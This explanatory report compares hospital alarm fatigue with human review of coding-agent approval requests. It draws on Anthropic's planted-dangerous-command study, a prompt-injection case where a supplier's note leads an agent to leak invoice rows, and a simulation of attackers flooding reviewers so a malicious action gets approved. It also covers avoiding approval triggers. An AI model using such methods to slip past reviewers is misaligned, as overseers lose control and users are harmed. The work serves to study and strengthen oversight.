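Two kinds of automatic hospital warning are useful comparisons for approval requests. Bedside monitors track a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Prescribing software warns a clinician who orders a drug that may be unsafe, for example because it interacts with another drug the patient takes. The medication warning is closer to an approval request because it appears before the action and the clinician has to override it to continue. A bedside alarm, like a security alert, reports something that has already begun. But researchers have filmed and timed nurses' responses to bedside alarms, which gives direct evidence of how people respond to repeated alarms.

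### False and unnecessary alarms at the bedside

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

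Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible alarms warning of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the monitor's channels, set off 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, so were about 80% of the other patients' alarms.

Many true alarms also needed no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines call for treatment if it lasts 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly detected it 168 times. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, but all 12 were cardiac arrests, so Drew and colleagues considered a 30-second wait before sounding the alarm too extreme. A ten-second wait would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept those 12.

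The monitors often had enough information to avoid a false alarm. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven channels, but the software didn't use all of them. Approval requests can be unnecessary for the same reason. For example, a harness might request approval to delete a file when it could first have checked whether a backup exists.

### How quickly nurses respond

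*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers 32 hospital studies, in which the share of alarms that needed action ranged from under 1% to 36%. Only two of the studies tested whether nurses who face more alarms respond more slowly. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) found that nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and about 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms, which does not fit the theory that false alarms teach nurses to ignore alarms. However, in a study of hospitalised children, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses took longer to respond the more non-actionable alarms there had been in the previous two hours.

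Both studies are observational, and fatigue is only one possible explanation for the slower responses. A nurse who has had many alarms in two hours has also spent time dealing with them and probably has sicker patients, so the nurse may be slower because there is more to do.

Bonafide's team later analysed 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm needed action. They got slightly slower with each hour of a shift. They responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, and if no family member was with the child.

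In an interview quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, Bonafide said the nurses had predicted well which alarms would matter. In a commentary, nursing researchers Sowan and Reed called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. Bonafide's reading seems better supported, since a nurse who can tell which alarms matter loses little by answering the rest late. Experienced nurses' slower responses could then reflect skill as much as fatigue. But actionable alarms are rare, so the one-minute average response to them probably comes from a small number of cases, and a single missed alarm can be fatal.

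Nurses also have clues that a reviewer of agent requests often lacks. They know the patient, they can learn something from the type of alarm, and a parent in the room can call for help. Two deletion requests can look identical to a reviewer who doesn't know what each table is for, so reviewers who put off requests that look unimportant will probably make more mistakes than these nurses did.

Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most urgent alarms as alarms increase, provided the monitor labels them reliably. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds for a less severe one. At the rates they report, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the time for severe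 alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. The study couldn't separate true alarms from false ones, and pressing a button to confirm an alarm doesn't prove that anyone assessed the patient.

Johansson and colleagues also interviewed 20 staff members. Almost all thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, though the nurse was probably ultimately responsible. One physician said that when the nurse was away, alarms could keep beeping because everyone else assumed they were somebody else's problem. An approval request sent to a team's shared channel has the same weakness, and adding staff will not fix it unless a specific person is responsible for the request.

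### Counts of alarm-related deaths

Official counts show that people die after alarm failures, but they don't reliably show how often. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the body that accredits most American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. It also cites 566 deaths in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database for January 2005 to June 2010. That is about 103 deaths a year in the FDA database and 23 in the Joint Commission's. The Joint Commission warns that most reports to it are voluntary and cover only a small share of events, which makes them unsuitable for estimating frequency.

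The term "alarm-related" also covers much more than alarm fatigue. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) examined 35 alarm-related deaths reported in Pennsylvania over six and a half years. In 14 cases staff had not connected the monitoring equipment, and in six more the patient had gone without monitoring around a diagnostic test. More than half of the deaths, 20 in total, therefore involved no alarm that staff could have ignored. The closest equivalent for agents is a harmful action that never triggers an approval request.

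Six of the other deaths involved an inadequate response. In four of those, the nurse was busy with another patient, which is a staffing problem. In a fifth, a team already in the room didn't react quickly to a ventilator alarm, and the hospital's report recommended training against "desensitization to alarms". Staff had silenced the alarm in four further cases. Fatigue may explain some of those, but one nurse had silenced the alarm in the room because a technician, who also had other duties, was supposed to be watching the monitors.

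### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

*Sorting Sounds* (America's Essential Hospitals, 2014) describes one of the best-known attempts to reduce alarms, at Boston Medical Center. In one cardiology unit, 28 monitored patients set off more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or about 450 each. Clinicians decided which alarms mattered, and the hospital silenced the others and required staff to respond to every alarm that remained. Audible alarms fell by 89%, to about 50 per patient per day, and the share of nursing staff who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%.

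The evidence on safety is much weaker. America's Essential Hospitals, which gave the project an award, reports that no incidents involving cardiac alarms followed. But serious incidents are rare in a unit of 28 patients. If such a unit normally had one every two years, it would have about a 60% chance of going a year without any, even if the project had changed nothing. The result suggests that the new settings had no gross errors, but it doesn't establish that patients became safer.

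Hospitals also disagree about which alarms to silence. Whalen and colleagues (2014), who ran the Boston project, gave the highest urgency to accelerated ventricular rhythm, a fairly slow abnormal rhythm, so that nurses would look at it as it happened. Drew and colleagues found that 95% of alarms for this rhythm were false and that guidelines advise against treating it. Their hospital therefore made the alarm a silent message, which they expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Silencing a warning that calls for no action looks right, whatever the effect on the total number of alarms.

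A 1997 randomised trial illustrates the danger of reducing alarms simply by making them harder to trigger. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* reports that researchers set the oxygen alarm for some patients recovering from surgery to sound at 85% instead of the usual 90%. These patients had 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of them had a true oxygen shortage lasting over a minute, compared with 2% of patients with the usual setting. The 90% alarm had been prompting staff to act before patients got worse.

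Other changes remove false alarms without hiding real ones. In another trial in the review, disposable monitor wires produced 29% fewer alarms about lost signals than reusable wires, with no reported harm. The equivalent for an agent would be to fix a harness that requests approval for a command because it can't parse the file name. That is safer than turning off approval requests for commands of that kind.

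The strongest improvement in patients' outcomes came from a programme that both cut alarms and monitored patients who had previously gone unmonitored. Taenzer and colleagues (2010) put every patient on a surgical or medical ward on an oxygen monitor, with wide limits and a delay before each alarm. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care roughly halved, with only four alarms per patient per day. The study can't separate the benefit of fewer alarms from that of more monitoring, but it suggests that wide coverage is practical if the limits are loose enough. For agents, this would mean checking every action automatically and asking a person about very few.

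Only five of the eight intervention studies in the review measured safety, and most compared a unit before and after several changes made at once. Some programmes also fail to relieve staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that adjusting the default limits and retraining nurses were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in a pilot in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit.

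Few studies check whether nurses respond better to alarms after an improvement programme. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* is one that does. It counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. After intensive care nurses received a manual, effective responses rose from 39% to 47%, but nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms.

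Hospitals can be confident that they can make wards quieter, but they have much less evidence that a quieter ward makes nurses more attentive to the remaining alarms. Recent reviews have not settled this question. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found that programmes combining several measures were associated with fewer non-actionable alarms and safer monitoring. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, note that researchers still do not agree on a definition of alarm fatigue. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, there is also no consensus on how to measure it, and evidence is lacking on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

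An oxygen alarm limit that worked in a hospital last year should work on similar patients this year, because a patient's oxygen level doesn't adapt to the limit. The same assumption is unsafe for agents, because an attacker who plants instructions for an agent can learn which actions run without an approval request and use only those.

### Medication warnings

When a clinician overrides a medication warning, the order goes ahead, so an override corresponds to an approval. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where 5.1 million prescribed medications led to 4.4 million warnings. Clinicians overrode 95% of the warnings and recorded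 no reason in 38% of cases.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped reading. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 warnings concern orders that the clinician should cancel. A perfect clinician would override 950 warnings, while one who clicks through everything would override 1,000. The two rates, 95% and 100%, look similar, but the second clinician lets through all 50 orders that should be cancelled. Likewise, a high approval rate for agent requests doesn't show whether the overseer is reading them.

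Researchers have experts read the patient's records and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. It was at least 63% for drug allergy warnings, where patients had often taken the drug before without trouble. For warnings about interactions between drugs, it ranged from 0% to 95%. The experts within each study mostly agreed, so the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, warnings and criteria. An organisation therefore can't rely on another's figure and has to examine a sample of its own approvals.

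Clinicians can still make many mistakes when a warning system is carefully designed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software filtered out many unimportant interaction warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings over three years. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. If that share held for all clinicians, about 19% of the warnings, or some 4,700, would have ended in an inappropriate override. The true number could be lower, since the sample came from the heaviest overriders. Some of the inappropriate overrides raised the risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

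Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at injuries from drugs, and all five reported more injuries after inappropriate overrides. This is better evidence of harm than an override rate, but it doesn't show that fatigue caused the overrides. A clinician may read the whole warning and still override it because of a mistaken belief about the drug.

Unlike reviewers of agent requests, clinicians chose the action they are asked to reconsider. A doctor who orders a drug has usually examined the patient and has a reason for the order. Many overrides are therefore well informed, though doctors may also be reluctant to change their minds about a drug they chose. A reviewer has no such attachment to an agent's command but may know nothing about it beyond the text of the request, so a quick approval is more likely to be uninformed than a doctor's quick override.

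### Too many warnings, or the same one too often

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for overrides: clinicians may be overloaded with information, or they may grow used to a particular warning. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. Their software showed drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine that was due.

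The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so acceptance could hardly fall further. The results are clearest for the reminders, and a typical clinician accepted 19% of those.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in reminder acceptance |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders five percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| More visits per year | No clear difference |
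| One more drug warning per visit | 91% higher |

The differences in acceptance are relative, so 30% lower means a fall from 20% to 14%. The researchers counted a reminder as repeated if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. The last result was unexpected, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that something they did not measure, such as patients taking many drugs, may explain it.

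If the first result is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, the acceptance rate falls to $0.7^2 \times 20\%$, or about 10%, and the clinician accepts only 0.5 per visit. The total accepted is proportional to $n \times 0.7^n$ for $n$ reminders, which peaks at about three per visit. The exact number won't carry over to agents, but a harness that adds requests to a task could similarly reduce the total scrutiny they receive.

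The result for repeats is harder to interpret. Clinicians who had rejected a reminder once rejected its repeats 88% of the time, perhaps only because their original reason still applied. That alone would lower the acceptance rate of anyone who gets many repeats, though probably by less than the study found. For example, if a clinician accepts 23% of new reminders and 12% of repeats, five percentage points more repeats would lower overall acceptance by about 3%, compared with the 10% in the study. The rest could be fatigue, or it could be that ignoring reminders produces more repeats, because an ignored reminder is likely to reappear at the patient's next visit.

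Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians paid less attention to new reminders over time. They could follow only six, and acceptance fell after an early peak for just one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule out a similar decline, particularly among clinicians who already received more than 4,000 reminders a year.

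The lack of a link with yearly visits also doesn't show that people read warnings just as carefully when rushed, because a clinician with twice as many visits may work twice as many days at the same pace.

A falling override rate can be misleading as well. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital removed irrelevant warnings and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. This could happen without any change in attention. If pharmacists accept seven of every 100 warnings and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they still accept seven of the remaining 50, an override rate of 86%. To show that attention has improved, a hospital would have to find that pharmacists catch more of the dangerous orders that the remaining warnings flag.

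If there are too many different warnings, the remedy is to remove or combine those that seldom change a decision. For agents, this means looking at the number of requests per task. Hiring another reviewer shortens the queue, but a data migration with twelve requests still requires its reviewer to answer all twelve. If the same warning keeps recurring, the software should save the answer and reuse it, and the other warnings can stay as they are.

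Drew and colleagues describe an extreme case of repeated alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. They propose that a monitor should report this kind of rhythm only when it starts and stops, and should offer to adjust a limit that a patient keeps crossing.

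An agent's harness could follow the same principle by requesting approval again only when something relevant has changed. For instance, after a reviewer allows an agent to delete temporary files from one folder, the harness could send no further requests until the agent tries another folder or another type of file. Deciding which changes are relevant is difficult. Cardiologists know which changes in heart rhythm matter, but the harness can't tell from a temporary file that another program has started to depend on it.

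## How reviewers of agent requests stop reading

Research on security alerts and hospital alarms is only indirect evidence about approval requests. In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test, in which researchers placed a dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary requests and counted how many people refused it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Auto mode hands most permission decisions to a classifier, a separate model that lets each action through or stops it. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester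 approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed. A person who reviews requests this casually therefore adds very little as a second check.

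Testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If everyone had done as well as the early group, about 180 testers would have refused the command, and more than 870 would still have approved it. The early and late figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the vendor randomized when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

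The most serious objection is that the testers were not working on their own code. Someone who reads a command to delete everything in a throwaway environment may reasonably not care, and the study would count that as a miss. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. People would match the classifier only if nearly 800 of the 910 testers who approved would have refused on their own projects. That is hard to believe, though the gap could plausibly be half as large.

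Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

The study also doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the result, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

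Anthropic had a product decision to justify, because it was about to make auto mode the default on most plans. It says that business customers who adopt the mode produce about 25% more code changes. It compared the classifier with people clicking through prompts, which favours the classifier. In March it had conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. The experiment makes a good case for replacing inattentive review, but it reveals little about attentive review because so few of the testers seem to have been checking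 carefully.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97%, according to the August announcement. The refusal rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, perhaps because the agent improved, the mix of users changed, or people were reading the prompts less.

As with overrides of medication warnings, the rate alone doesn't show which is true. Developers' own accounts are more informative. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share varied by kind of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code,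 61% still approved some kind of action this way, so developers who checked the code carefully didn't reliably check the actions that produced it.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), so ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to be the cause. People who use agents a lot hear of more incidents and see more prompts, which could explain the difference, but it remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, so the 64% is a rough guide at best, but unlike the 97%, it is direct evidence of careless approval.

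### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. This is probably partly because they read the plans, which are in ordinary language, usually cover a whole task, and describe what the user wants done. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treats drafting a plan with the agent as a form of oversight in its own right.

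But people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, and rejecting a plan before work has started wastes little effort. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, when developers stepped in, 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. The 39% is good evidence that users engage with plans, but Anthropic didn't put a dangerous step into a plan, so it is unclear whether users would have noticed one.

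Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what a single command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

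A command that is harmless on its own can also do harm because of the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the reviewer no reason to object.

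They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
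| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Better prompts also take longer to answer. At 16 seconds per request, a reviewer could answer about 220 requests an hour, and at 33 seconds, about 110. An organisation that improves its prompts without reducing their number may therefore overload its reviewers.

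The best unit of review is therefore probably larger than a command and more specific than a plan. A plan such as "Remove unused tables" lets a reviewer object to the aim but doesn't show that `orders_2023` would be deleted. A better request would list every table the agent intends to delete and when a program last read it, so the reviewer would make one informed decision instead of forty. The harness would have to block the deletion of any table not on the list, because an agent can depart from its plan.

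### Why people approve harmful requests

The decline called approval fatigue can have several causes. One is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. After 200 similar prompts, a reviewer may hardly notice what the next one contains, even after a good night's sleep. Another is decision fatigue, in which people choose less well after making many decisions, and which rest should reverse. The decline in Anthropic's study fits either explanation, because testers who had seen more prompts had also made more decisions. Testing them after a break, or with a prompt that looked different, could distinguish the two causes.

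The best field data on habituation come from public software projects, where people review code changes that agents propose. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

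Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who trusted the agents more would still inspect the code just as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection. If agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would have had less to comment on, however closely they read it, and some of the rise in approvals would be justified. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up, found that the comments people did write stayed just as varied and technically specific.

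Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even the first request a reviewer sees. In a related trial of how readily experts defer to an agent, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts study a dataset with a coding agent's help. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

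Both options in the trial were defensible and the agent argued honestly for its choice, so following it was not a mistake. This makes the trial evidence of deference, not of automation bias in the strict sense. It is still relevant to approval requests, because the agent has already chosen the action and the reviewer has to find a reason to object.

Reviewers also look less hard for danger when harmful requests are rare, because they correctly expect the next request to be safe. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of commands meant to be obviously dangerous. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. But the volunteers also knew their job was to approve or deny requests, and the studies differ in other ways, so rarity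 can't explain the whole gap.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that reviewers may keep approving requests because they are under pressure to deliver, which taking breaks or redesigning prompts would not relieve.

The right remedy depends on the cause. In Anthropic's study, 83% of testers missed the command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Rarity, automation bias and habits from earlier work are more likely than fatigue within the session to explain most of those misses. Giving reviewers more breaks would probably not be enough on its own.

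### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how asking for more approvals could make an agent less safe. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have answered $C$ requests, their capacity. Each further request then lowers the chance of catching one by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.2. If $\ell$ is the number of requests so far, the reviewer's reliability is

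$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 25, reliability is perfect up to the 25th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

In the simulation, rules and a language model give each action a risk score, and the harness sends every action at or above a threshold to a reviewer for approval. A dangerous action can get through because it scored below the threshold or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second, so safety rises and then falls as the harness sends more actions for review.

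| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for approval at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Once the reviewer is past capacity, each harmless request lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous one by two percentage points, until the reviewer's reliability reaches its minimum. One needless request ahead of ten dangerous ones can therefore let an extra 0.2 dangerous actions through on average. A request is worth sending only if the chance that the reviewer will catch a danger in it outweighs this loss.

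These results come from a simulation with no real reviewers, using 125 actions that Turan alone labelled. Turan chose mostly difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 count as dangerous, including many that only needed a person's approval. Real agents' actions are harmful far less often. The labels are also debatable. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority verdict matched Turan's label only 74% of the time. Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and calls for a human study to measure how fast they tire.

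Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, less than the minimum Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. This suggests that the model is much too optimistic about people. With such reviewers, no threshold would catch more than about 17% of dangerous actions, so adjusting the threshold would matter less than getting people to read. The model is more useful for reviewers who start out attentive, such as a small team that approves changes to a production database.

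Turan also simulates an attacker who floods the reviewer with harmless actions before a malicious one. If the harness asks about most routine actions, the reviewer soon tires enough to approve the malicious request. With a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the harness asks about only a quarter of routine actions, the attacker needs roughly twice as many harmless actions before the attack starts to work, but with enough of them it succeeds as often as when the harness asks about most.

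Asking less often therefore delays the problem but does not solve it. The simulation also assumes that the malicious action always triggers a request, but an attacker who knows the rules for asking may be able to avoid triggering one.

### Whether agents erode the skills oversight needs

Turan's reviewer loses attention over a run of requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage can be lasting. To oversee an agent, a person has to follow its work, know the subject well enough to spot a mistake, and be willing to object. Agents produce more material than people can follow, take over the work that builds and maintains people's expertise, and present fluent proposals that are easy to accept. As agents become more capable, people get less practice and are least prepared when a rare failure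 requires them to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983, calling it an irony of automation.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later agents will then produce more of these summaries, making careful review even harder.

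Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions, rotating reviewers, and requiring people to do some of the work without an agent. They also suggest planting errors and giving a reviewer who misses one a break or retraining.

Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from older forms of automation, from other uses of AI such as essay writing, and from people's own reports. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible but doesn't establish that approving agents' requests causes it. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.

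A stronger reply is that experienced users who stop reading every prompt are overseeing agents in a different way, by moving their attention to where it is more useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise interprets the figures as oversight changing form instead of disappearing.

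The interruption figures are evidence that experienced users keep paying attention, but weaker evidence that those users would prevent serious harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Users who have turned off approvals can object only by interrupting, so part of the increase in interruptions may be objections they would otherwise have made by denying a request. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more engaged from the start.

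Interrupting an agent works well when it is slowly rewriting the wrong file, because the user can stop it halfway and restore the original. It offers little protection against a deletion that takes less than a second. Like a veto window, it also works only if someone is watching.

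## How the threshold for asking gets loosened

People who are tired of approval requests can also change the settings so that fewer appear. Many of these changes are sensible, because most requests are for harmless actions. But people usually make the changes to get work moving again, and the fact that work then moves faster is not evidence that a change was safe.

### From a slow queue to a standing rule

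In the earlier example, 50 agents send 150 requests an hour and two reviewers can answer only 120. Agents stall and their users complain. Suppose someone notices that 60 of the 150 requests are to run Python scripts, nearly all harmless, and adds an allow-rule for Python. The load falls to 90 requests an hour, the mean wait falls to about 1.3 minutes, and users stop complaining, so the rule stays in place.

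Short waits then make it attractive to run more agents. Each agent now sends 1.8 requests an hour, so the reviewers are fully loaded again at 67 agents, and the team looks for another kind of request to allow. By then, about 80 scripts an hour run without review. The organisation has come to depend on the Python rule, which took seconds to add, because without it the reviewers would face 201 requests an hour.

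A team can also make an agent ask less often by lowering the confidence level below which it must request approval. HiveMQ suggests that agents ask only when their confidence is below a set value, such as 0.85. Lowering that value to 0.7 would shorten the queue. If a language model supplies the confidence figure, an update that made the model report higher confidence would also shorten the queue, even if nobody changed the settings.

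Coding agents make it easy for users to waive future approval requests in the middle of a task. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, one of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing this for a shell command saves a permanent rule for the whole repository, whereas permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows a Codex prompt for a long command that replaces one word in one file. The prompt includes an option to turn off approval requests for `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file the agent has access to.

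### Why nothing seems to go wrong

Suppose one in 50,000 of the Python scripts does 100,000 dollars of damage. At the original rate of 60 an hour, 480 scripts run in an eight-hour day, so the team can expect an accident about once every five months. It has an 82% chance of getting through the first month without one. Yet the expected loss is 960 dollars a day, more than twice the 400 dollars that a third reviewer would cost. The team sees the benefit within an hour, but will probably have forgotten the rule by the time an accident happens.

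The rule might still be the right choice. A third reviewer would be worth the money only if reviewers caught more than about 42% of the damaging scripts. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the company would save money by not asking. But the team doesn't know the accident rate or its reviewers' catch rate. The rule also ends the reviewers' refusals, which had given the team some idea of how often agents proposed something harmful.

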